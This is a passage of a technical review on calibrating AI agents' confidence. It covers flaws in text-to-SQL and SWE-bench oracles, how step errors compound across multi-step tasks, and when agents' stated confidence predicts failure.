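| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 9.97% | 18.05% | 8.08 |
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.84% | 12.95% | 3.11 |

In a harder test, they calibrated on nine of the databases and tested on the other ten. The differences were similar. The smallest was 2.73 points, for XiYanSQL, so the full range was 2.73 to 10.23 points.

The suite could only raise the error rate, because a query has to match on the original database as well as on all the others, so the important finding is the size of the increase. For three of the four models, the measured error was about twice the limit. Changing the confidence score didn't help. Liu and colleagues tried six, including two based on token probabilities, which don't depend on any database, and the gap was between 2.7 and 10.2 points for all of them.

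Using the suite for both the groups and the calibration labels brought the error rate on the suite back to about 10%. Almost all of this improvement came from abstaining more. The system chose the same query as before 97% of the time, but the share of questions it answered fell by 14 to 17 points for three of the models and by 5 points for XiYanSQL.

### What SQL experts decided

A stricter oracle isn't necessarily more accurate, so two SQL experts judged all 1,028 distinct answers that two of the models gave in one run. They had to run each query and didn't see the reference query or either oracle's label. They agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of cases.

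| Model | One database | Suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

By the experts' judgement, the systems gave wrong answers about twice as often as the 10% limit allowed. The suite's figure was too low for one model and too high for the other. The exact numbers depend on how one counts answers to unclear questions, but the figure from one database was too low by 6 to 12 percentage points under all nine methods that Liu and colleagues tried. These error rates are shares of all questions, but both systems answered more than nine in ten, so their selective risk was only a little higher.

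The evidence is narrow, since all four models were built on Qwen models and the experts checked only two of the four. But it comes from the standard way of calibrating execution agreement, and the error is large.

The suite can reject a right answer when the reference query is wrong. One question asks for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case, finds nobody, and returns an empty table, while the model's query returns the number. Another question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the values alphabetically and returns a Citroën. The model's query converts them to numbers and returns a Mazda.

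Other rejections come from unclear questions or unrealistic data. If two animals tie for youngest, one query may return both and another only one, and either could be right under the question's wording. The suite's random databases can also contain data that a real database wouldn't, such as one country name with several country codes.

To see how common these causes were, Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer classify all 2,779 answers that the suite rejected. It labeled only 35% as real mistakes and attributed 32% to suspected errors in the reference query, 26% to unclear questions and 6% to unrealistic data. These labels come from a model, but the experts reached similar figures for the two models they checked, judging 37% and 36% of the rejected answers wrong.

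The suite also accepts wrong answers. A query that makes the same mistake as the reference query will match its results on every database. The experts judged 17.7% of XiYanSQL's accepted answers and 15.1% of Kwai-32B's to be wrong. Adding databases tests more thoroughly whether a query is equivalent to the reference query, but it can't show whether the reference query answers the question.

An audit that reviews only the rejected answers can also mislead. When Liu and colleagues counted rejected answers as correct if the AI reviewer considered them acceptable, but left the accepted answers unchanged, the original calibration seemed to overstate the error rate by 3 to 5 points. The experts' labels for both groups showed that it had understated the rate.

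### Errors in the reference queries

Two other SQL experts checked a sample of 153 of the benchmark's reference queries without seeing any model's answers. Liu and colleagues estimate from these checks that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query, give or take about 5 percentage points. The experts worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew the hypothesis.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) found a similar problem in BIRD. Four models checked the reference queries for 106 questions about a financial database and flagged 65. Two of the researchers examined these and found 27 incorrect reference queries, 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors. One question asks about 1998/9/2, but the reference query selects 20 August 1997.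 Another asks for the oldest person, but the reference query returns the youngest.

The researchers call these "candidate" errors because experts wrote the original queries and might defend some of them. Nobody examined the 41 questions that no model flagged, and those may contain more errors. The financial database is only one of many in BIRD, so the figure of a quarter is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

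A benchmark with this many defects can't confirm that a system keeps errors below 5%, because even a perfect system would lose points wherever the reference query returns the wrong rows. Some defects are easy to find by running the reference queries on their own databases. Empty results, numerical comparisons on text columns, and joins without a condition are all worth checking.

### Why a score does well under its own oracle

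With execution agreement, the same database is often used to compute the confidence score and to label results as correct. To separate these two uses, Liu and colleagues built the groups once from the original database and once from the suite, then tested each version against both sets of labels. The table shows the AUROCs for Kwai-32B.

| Groups built from | Labels from one database | Labels from the suite |
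|---|---|---|
| One database | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Suite | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues found that each version did better under the labels from its own oracle in all 16 comparisons, which covered four agreement scores on four models. The two scores based on token probabilities did not show this reversal.

The shop's small tables suggest one reason. On the first database, queries A and B happen to return the same names, so they fall in one group, agreement looks high, and the oracle marks A as right. The score and the label are both wrong, but because they match, the prediction looks successful. The second database would split the group and show that A is wrong.

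Another possible reason is that groups built from the suite really are better at detecting unreliable answers. The experts' labels give some support to both explanations. For Kwai-32B, the suite version led by 9.2 points of AUROC under the suite's labels and by 7.0 under the experts' labels. For XiYanSQL, its lead shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The earlier AUROCs for execution agreement probably need the same caution, because Richardson used one database for both purposes, as did Entezari Maleki and colleagues. The rule for comparing results may also matter. Venkat and Anjali used a lenient rule both to group results and to mark answers, which may partly explain why their AUROC was lower under the benchmark's stricter rule.

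### Tests as oracles for code

For most programs, the oracle is a set of tests rather than a reference query. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and distinguished plausible patches from correct ones. A patch, or proposed change to a program, is plausible if the patched program passes a given set of tests, but correct only if the program does what it is supposed to do.

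Weak tests let wrong patches through. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, with tests taken from the developers' own changes. In one task, the program has to convert a password to text before passing it on. The test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two steps. They first had a model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then, much like Zhong and colleagues, they generated subtly wrong patches that still passed and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

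*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found lower rates. A manual analysis of one agent's patches found a rate of 12.75%. A study of three systems found an average of 7.8% and traced the problem to a flaw in how the benchmark validates patches. The studies covered different agents, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the new tests may also reject valid patches, although Yu and colleagues tried to loosen any that were tied to the developers' own solution.

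Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description.

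One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution fails if it uses any other name. Another task describes one bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks still make up about 16% of all 500.

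OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests checked too little.

Weak and strict tests distort measured calibration in opposite directions. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in each of 100 patches, and 80 are correct. If weak tests also pass 10 wrong patches, the agent looks perfectly calibrated. If strict tests instead reject 10 correct patches, it looks overconfident by 20 points when the true gap is 10. A benchmark with both faults could give almost any result, and the overall pass rate wouldn't show which fault was responsible.

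Memory can distort the results further. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, but its reasoning on one of them included an unstated parameter that the model remembered from a later version of the software. Confidence based on having seen the solution before would look justified on the benchmark but would be no use on a company's private code.

An agent's own tests are even weaker evidence. If an agent misreads a request and writes tests from the same misreading, its program will pass them. Wu and colleagues separate the tests a system can see while it works from those held back for the final check. In one older setup for repairing PHP, the patched program helped run the tests used to judge it.

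### What the guarantee covers

Conformal risk control limits whatever loss the labels record. With benchmark labels, that loss is how often the system returns rows that differ from the reference query's. The shop wants to know how often the agent misunderstands its requests. To find out, it would need people who know the business to mark the agent's answers to a sample of the shop's past requests. With a 5% limit, the formula requires at least 19 marked answers. It allows no wrong answers in a sample of 19, and up to 19 in a sample of 399.

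Even perfect labels of this kind would not measure harm. The loss is 1 for any wrong answer, whether the agent puts a wrong name in a draft report or closes a customer's account, and 0 for a correct UPDATE that sets off 1,840 unwanted e-mails.

The method also works with other losses, as long as they have an upper limit and never increase as the threshold rises. The shop could count a mistake in a report as 0.01 and an unwanted e-mail to thousands of customers as 1. But neither a reference query nor a set of tests supplies those numbers, so somebody would have to trace what each past action changed and decide how bad it was. The guarantee would also stop holding once somebody installed another trigger, because the next request would no longer come from the same conditions as the calibration set.

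## Does confidence in each step add up to confidence in the whole task?

A text-to-SQL question takes one query, but an agent's task usually takes many steps. To close the shop's accounts, an agent might list the tables, read their columns, count the matching customers, write the command, run it and check the result. Suppose a longer task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent gets all 20 right in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰). Every step would meet the rule "act if at least 95% sure", but almost two runs in three would contain a mistake.

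If each step goes wrong in five of 100 runs and the errors are linked, the whole task could succeed in anywhere from 0% to 95% of those runs.

- At best, the same five runs go wrong at every step, and the other 95 contain no mistakes. The figure can't be higher, because the first step alone goes wrong in five runs.
- At worst, no two steps go wrong in the same run. Twenty steps with five errors each make 100 errors, one for every run, so no run is free of mistakes.

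For steps with success rates p₁ to p_T, the same reasoning gives

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pₜ)) ≤ share of runs with every step right ≤ smallest pₜ.

Errors tend to cluster when they share a cause. An agent that misreads the request at the start will probably get several later steps wrong in the same run. If each step's success rate stays the same, this clustering raises the share of flawless runs above 36%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

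All these figures assume that one wrong step ruins the task, but agents often notice a mistake and try again. If the agent repairs 60% of its mistakes, only 2% of steps leave a lasting error, and 67% of runs succeed (0.98²⁰). If it repairs all of them, every run succeeds, which is above the supposed maximum of 95%. Repair isn't always possible, though. The shop's agent can rewrite a faulty SELECT query, but it can't recall a sent e-mail.

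### Calibrated steps and miscalibrated tasks

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for whole runs. Step scores are calibrated if, of the steps given 80%, 80% achieve their local goal. A trajectory score estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed, and the agent can update it after every step. Trajectory scores are calibrated if, at each step number, 80% of the runs given 80% eventually succeed.

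An agent can be calibrated on each step without being calibrated on the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that takes two steps that both depend on the same coin toss.

| When the steps are right | Step 1 right | Step 2 right | Product of the two | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on heads | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Step 1 on heads, step 2 on tails | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

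An agent that gives every step 50% confidence has perfectly calibrated step scores in both rows. Multiplying the step scores gives 25% in each row, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

One could avoid the problem by redefining a "right" step as one after which the task can still succeed. In the second row, step 1 would then never count as right, because step 2 always fails after it. But nobody can tell during a run whether success is still possible, so scoring steps this way is as hard as predicting the task's outcome.

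### How much linked errors matter

Multiplication does work with the right numbers. Let qₖ be the chance that step k is right given that every earlier step was right, and let Rₖ be the chance that the first k steps are all right. Then R_T = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T, however the errors are linked. The mistake is to use pₖ, the step's overall success rate, in place of qₖ. Lin and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most the sum of the gaps |qₖ − pₖ|, and that each gap is

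qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) ÷ Rₖ₋₁),

where ρₖ is the correlation between step k being right and all the earlier steps being right. The last factor grows as flawless runs become rarer, so the same correlation matters more late in a long run.

Suppose the correlation is 0.1 at every step of the 20-step job. If every earlier step was right, the second step is right 95.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the twentieth about 97.2%. These changes raise the share of flawless runs from 36% to 48%. The bound allows a difference of up to 28 points, more than twice the actual 12, and in one of Lin and colleagues' 20-step settings it becomes useless at correlations of about 0.13. The proof also doesn't cover task success if the agent can repair mistakes.

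Overconfidence in individual steps can distort the estimate for the whole task more than linked errors do. If an agent reports 99% confidence in steps that are right 95% of the time, the product over 20 steps is 82% instead of 36%. Lin and colleagues saw this effect in chains of four unrelated questions, where the step scores had expected calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 and their products had errors of 0.36 to 0.53. In the one setting where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence in the steps shifted the product by about 0.47, while the link between errors shifted it by only about 0.05.

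### Runs of up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues also tested agents on tasks with several steps. Two models had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Two smaller models did household jobs in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with a limit of 50 steps. At every step, each agent stated its confidence in the current action and its chance of completing the task.

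ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate how many actions remain, so a step counted as right if it didn't move the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates for the first 20 steps gave 49.0%, but 62.2% of the runs that lasted 20 steps had no wrong step. For all 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%. Errors therefore clustered, which is the assumption behind the formula's prediction that the product will be too low.

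A run could fail even when none of its steps was marked wrong. Of Qwen's 512 runs, 311 had no step marked wrong, but only about 263 succeeded. At least 48 must therefore have failed without a wrong step, presumably by using up the 50 steps on harmless actions that made no progress.

The agents often recovered from their first wrong step but still usually failed the task. Qwen got back to where it had been before the error in 60% of the affected runs, but only 10% of them succeeded. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents using too much of their 50-step budget to undo their mistakes.

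The stated chance of success at each step, or checkpoint, was compared with the final outcome. Pooling all the checkpoints gives an ordinary expected calibration error (ECE), but errors in opposite directions can cancel. A second measure therefore subtracts the actual success rate of the runs still going from their average stated chance, separately for early and late steps. A positive number means overconfidence.

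| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | Early gap, in points | Late gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most of those still going near the limit are failing, and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. For Qwen2.5-32B, the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125 hid the fact that its estimates went from 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth. Rescaling the pooled scores cut the ECE to a very low 0.028 but hardly changed the gaps late in the runs.

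On the same ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its late actions was 31 points too low, while its confidence in the whole task was 42 points too high. An operator therefore can't use the error in one score to correct the other.

Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated chance of success with a baseline that used only the step number. On ALFWorld, the baseline was much better at ranking successful runs above failures, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. An AUROC below 0.5 means that Llama tended to give failing runs higher scores than successful ones. On HotpotQA, where most runs had about three steps, the step number was nearly useless. Gemini's stated chance ranked runs better than the baseline but was much worse calibrated, and Qwen2.5-32B's small lead in ranking (0.591 against 0.562) could be random variation. The long runs used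 only small open models, so stronger agents may do better on them. Still, any confidence score for a long task should at least outperform the step number.

### Combining the step scores

Several simple methods turn step scores into one score for the task. Suppose the shop's agent takes four steps. It reads the table (0.99), writes the UPDATE (0.60), runs it (0.99) and reports the result (0.98).

| Method | Score | Assumption about failure |
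|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.98 | The agent's final confidence reflects every earlier mistake |
| Mean | 0.89 | Every step matters equally, and sure steps make up for a doubtful one |
| Minimum | 0.60 | The weakest step decides the outcome, and the number of steps doesn't matter |
| Product | 0.58 | Errors are independent, and any one of them ruins the task |

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the results for ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.

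| Method | ALFWorld ECE | ALFWorld AUROC | WebShop ECE | WebShop AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.306 | 0.913 | 0.335 | 0.863 |
| Mean | 0.286 | 0.783 | 0.342 | 0.758 |
| Minimum | 0.255 | 0.667 | 0.329 | 0.608 |

Confidence at the last step was by far the best at separating successful runs from failed ones, probably because an agent at the end of a run can often tell whether it has reached the goal. By then, however, it is too late to prevent a failure. The lowest confidence at any step was slightly better calibrated but ranked runs poorly, perhaps because many successful runs also contain a low-confidence step.

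These AUROCs are much higher than Lin and colleagues' figures for ALFWorld, but the tests differ. Zhang and colleagues scored each run once, after it had ended, and used the agent's confidence in its actions. Lin and colleagues pooled estimates of task success from every step, including those made when the agent had seen very little.

On τ²-bench, whose customer-service tasks are closer to the shop's, Oh and colleagues averaged token probabilities, the spread of those probabilities, or stated confidence over each run. For GPT-4.1, the AUROCs were 0.58 to 0.60 on retail tasks and 0.61 to 0.69 on telecom tasks. For Kimi-K2.5 on retail tasks, they were 0.47 to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

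#### Giving some steps more weight

A plain average gives a harmless search as much weight as the command that closes the accounts. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, weight each step by how far the agent seems to have strayed:

U = √( (1 ÷ N) × Σ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² ).

Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from token probabilities, and Wᵢ is its weight. Squaring makes large values count for more. If we use one minus confidence as the uncertainty in the four-step example, the ordinary mean is 0.11, while this formula gives 0.20 with all weights at 1. Doubling the weight of the UPDATE raises the result to 0.40.

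To choose the weights, a language model measures how poorly the run so far fits the question and how poorly each observation fits the action before it. A second model, trained on hand-labelled runs, uses these two measurements to classify the agent as on track, somewhat off track or far off track. The table compares AUROCs for the best score from the final step alone, the formula with equal weights, and the formula with learned weights.

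| Model and benchmark | Final step | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, StrategyQA | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The weights helped a lot on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, but hardly at all for GPT-4o on the other two. Using the two distances directly, without any hand-labelled runs, worked about as well and gave Llama 70B a higher score on StrategyQA, 0.809. The method assumes that a step is more dangerous if it seems unrelated to the question. That may be true of a search for facts, but the shop's faulty UPDATE is closely related to the request.

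#### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

An agent is sometimes certain about a step only because it has already made an uncertain choice. Suppose it is equally likely to pick either of two customer tables, and then always writes the one query that suits the table it picked. Once it has picked a table, there is no uncertainty about the query. Before that, there are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the query, all from the choice of table.

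Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, add this inherited part to each step's own uncertainty:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here yₜ is the decision at step t, H is entropy, and I is mutual information, which is how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about this one. Calculating I exactly would require following every possible path. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step, follows one of them, and uses how different the others were to estimate how much uncertainty to pass on. It repeats this over several complete runs.

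UProp improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over methods designed for single answers on operating-system tasks and questions that need several facts. Its estimate assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. This can fail in SQL, where changing `<` to `>` is a small edit with a very different result. Like execution agreement, UProp misses a mistake that the agent makes every time, and the shop could use it only on a copy of its system.

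### Learning from complete runs

With enough labelled runs, one can learn which patterns precede failure instead of using the formulas. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of a run, such as how they change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and what they look like in the first and last steps. A simple logistic model uses these features to estimate the chance of success. The table compares the version that keeps only the most useful features with simpler scores, on three of the eight benchmarks. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

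| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| Token probabilities, all steps | 0.110 / 0.692 | 0.414 / 0.649 | 0.685 / 0.551 |
| Learned from 48 features | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The learned score was best throughout, but it improved calibration much more than ranking. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, while the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. An agent that nearly always fails can look well calibrated if its score is nearly always low, as with the constant score in the ten-query example.

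Like the small trained verifiers for SQL, a model trained on one kind of task did poorly on another. After training on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, it had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. Training on seven benchmarks together worked better. On the eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use, this general model had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model trained on GAIA itself, but the GAIA model ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647.

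All these scores can be calculated only after the run ends, so they can help someone decide whether to trust an answer but not whether to let the agent execute an UPDATE. How informative an agent's confidence is earlier in a task is a separate question.

### Stopping a doubtful step

A score for one step can still identify a doubtful action before the agent carries it out. In the four-step example, the 0.60 for the UPDATE shows where the problem is before any account has changed, while the task score of 0.58 doesn't show which step is doubtful.

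*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* uses step confidence in this way:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains any doubts.
2. If its confidence is at or above a threshold, usually 0.85, it carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, it holds the action back and samples three new proposals that address the doubts.
4. It carries out the proposal with the best combination of confidence and agreement.
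5. The confidence and explanation stay in its memory, so later steps can take them into account.

On ALFWorld, this raised the share of successful tasks from 63.6% for ReAct to 74.3%, and on WebShop from 29.3% to 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues write that on ALFWorld the method corrected 14.3% of ReAct's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes. These percentages match the overall gain only if they are shares of all 140 tasks, with 20 failures becoming successes and five successes becoming failures. In that case, the method corrected about two in five of ReAct's failures.

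The extra thinking sometimes made things worse. Confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in those that succeeded, because the thinking reinforced a bad plan. In Richardson's SQL test, GPT-4o-mini also became almost certain after reviewing its own queries. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 didn't solve the problem, since it added little accuracy and a great deal of computation.

A threshold also can't catch mistakes that the agent makes confidently. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the two models' confidence in their first wrong action averaged 86% and 84%. A rough calculation from the study's other figures suggests that this was no lower than the models' usual confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was more useful in strong models and less reliable in those with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

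The shop could let the agent run SELECT queries freely and require a second check of any UPDATE, whatever confidence the agent states. Whether that check would improve the outcome depends on who or what does it.

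## When does an agent know that its task will fail?

A warning helps an operator only if it comes before the damage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent's confidence at its last step was the best sign of failure, but the shop's agent reaches that step after the e-mails have gone out. How early an agent's confidence becomes a useful sign of failure depends on the task, and three studies from 2026 measured this for web research, coding and customer service.

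### Web research

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, whose answers take persistent searching to find, and from HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. The models could search the web or read a page up to 80 times per question. They tried each question eight times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every action.

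At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, stated confidence and four scores based on token probabilities all averaged 0.60 or less, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Training a classifier on all five signals didn't help. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62.

The agents were also badly overconfident. Halfway through a run, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%.

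To see what this means for deferral, suppose an operator stops every run whose confidence is below a threshold. The table applies Li and colleagues' average results to 100 runs, of which 62 would fail and 38 would succeed.

| When the operator checks | Stop if confidence is below | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38 of 62 | 18 of 38 |
| Halfway | 90% | 60 of 62 | 33 of 38 |
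| At the end | 80% | 29 of 62 | 2 of 38 |
| At the end | 90% | 47 of 62 | 6 of 38 |

The stricter rule stops nearly every run when applied at the halfway point. In practice, an operator couldn't apply it exactly then, because nobody knows when a run is half over until it has ended.

### Why early confidence says little about a search

According to Li and colleagues, this happens because agents often switch from one line of search to another, so their early confidence is about a path they later abandon. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate (60%), and then combined the two clues (55%). That search led to the right man, Francis Bartels, and confidence rose to 95%.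 A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell to 55% would have ended this one just as the agent found the right path.

To count such switches, Li and colleagues searched the runs for phrases like "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. These counts are probably too low, because the phrases missed about a quarter of the switches in hand-labelled runs.

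If the explanation is right, confidence should become informative after the last switch. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark in the five steps before that switch, and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

Hard questions could produce both more switches and less informative confidence, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for one model, separately on hard, medium and easy questions. The pattern held in all three groups. On hard questions, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it.

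This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has read more pages. Confidence might have improved by then even without a switch. A better test would compare steps at the same distance from the end in runs with and without a recent switch.

The wording of the question is another possible cause. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues asked agents how likely the next action was to find useful information, not how confident they were in the whole task. They therefore tried two other wordings with one model, both asking for the chance that the current path would lead to the right answer. Confidence was still a weak predictor early on and a much better one at the end. These wordings still don't quite measure confidence in the task, because an agent could rightly give its current path a low chance and still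 expect to succeed by changing course.

### Coding

For a coding agent, the last step may not help much either. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which on average require changes to about four files. A separate copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success at different points:

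1. Before the work, it saw the task and the existing code.
2. During the work, it saw the agent's actions up to 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
3. After the work, it saw the finished patch.
4. In another version of the final review, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

The reviewing copies could read files but couldn't run code or tests. Each cell in the table gives the average predicted chance of success, then the AUROC.

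| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.58 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 0.53 | 77% / 0.51 | 62% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 0.64 | 61% / 0.55 | 47% / 0.64 |

For all three models, the estimate made before any work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Seeing the finished patch therefore didn't clearly help.

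Faulty tests may explain some of the overconfidence, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, but they probably don't explain all of it. Even if 30 of GPT-5.2-Codex's failures were correct patches, its success rate would be 65%, still below the predicted 73%. Faulty tests could also have lowered the AUROCs by mislabeling patches.

#### Doubt during the work

Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell in both successful and failed runs, so the drop was a poor warning of failure. Claude's average estimate went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period, while GPT-5.2-Codex's stayed at about 0.53 or below throughout and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

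Claude's calibration error also fell, from 0.31 at the first check to 0.19 at the second, because its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate of 27%. But the estimates had become worse at showing which runs would fail, so an operator who looked only at calibration would have thought the warning was improving.

#### What asking for bugs changes

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates, which reduced the calibration error for all three models. In one task, a patch that was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working because the small change looked right. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25% after finding that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response.

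GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates improved in a different way. Looking for bugs lowered its confidence by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on patches that failed, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had much the same effect. Platt scaling of the ordinary review's estimates gave far better calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the AUROC, which stayed at 0.58.

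For the other two models, looking for bugs seems to have added information about which patches would fail. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on passing ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Neither difference was statistically significant. The bug search also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Customer service and other tool use

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested five models on two benchmarks in which agents call tools over several turns. The study used 200 tasks from one of them, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). A run passes if its tool calls and final response meet the task's requirements.

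The other is τ²-bench, in which a second model plays a customer of a shop, an airline or a telecom company. For retail and airline tasks, the benchmark replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment and compares the resulting database with the one the reference actions produce. The two must match exactly. Airline tasks can also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts, and in 40 of the 114 retail tasks a model judges parts of the agent's behaviour. Telecom tasks mainly test whether the final state meets specified conditions.

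These checks are closer to the account job than a comparison of query results is, because they test what the agent changed. Comparing databases would still miss the shop's e-mails, which aren't recorded in its tables unless something logs them.

The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models. Token probabilities come from the text of each action, averaged over the run. For self-assessment, the agent's model was given the transcript and asked whether the task had succeeded, and the score was the probability it assigned to "true". For agreement, each agent did the task three more times, and the score was how similar the set of tools it used was across runs. The score in the last row is based on the number of turns the agent took, with shorter runs rated more likely to succeed.

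| Score | BFCL | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.52–0.70 | 0.47–0.69 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Self-assessment | 0.75–0.85 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.61–0.85 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.68–0.77 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.22–0.82 | 0.38–0.85 |
| Number of turns | Not tested | 0.51–0.74 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.40–0.83 |

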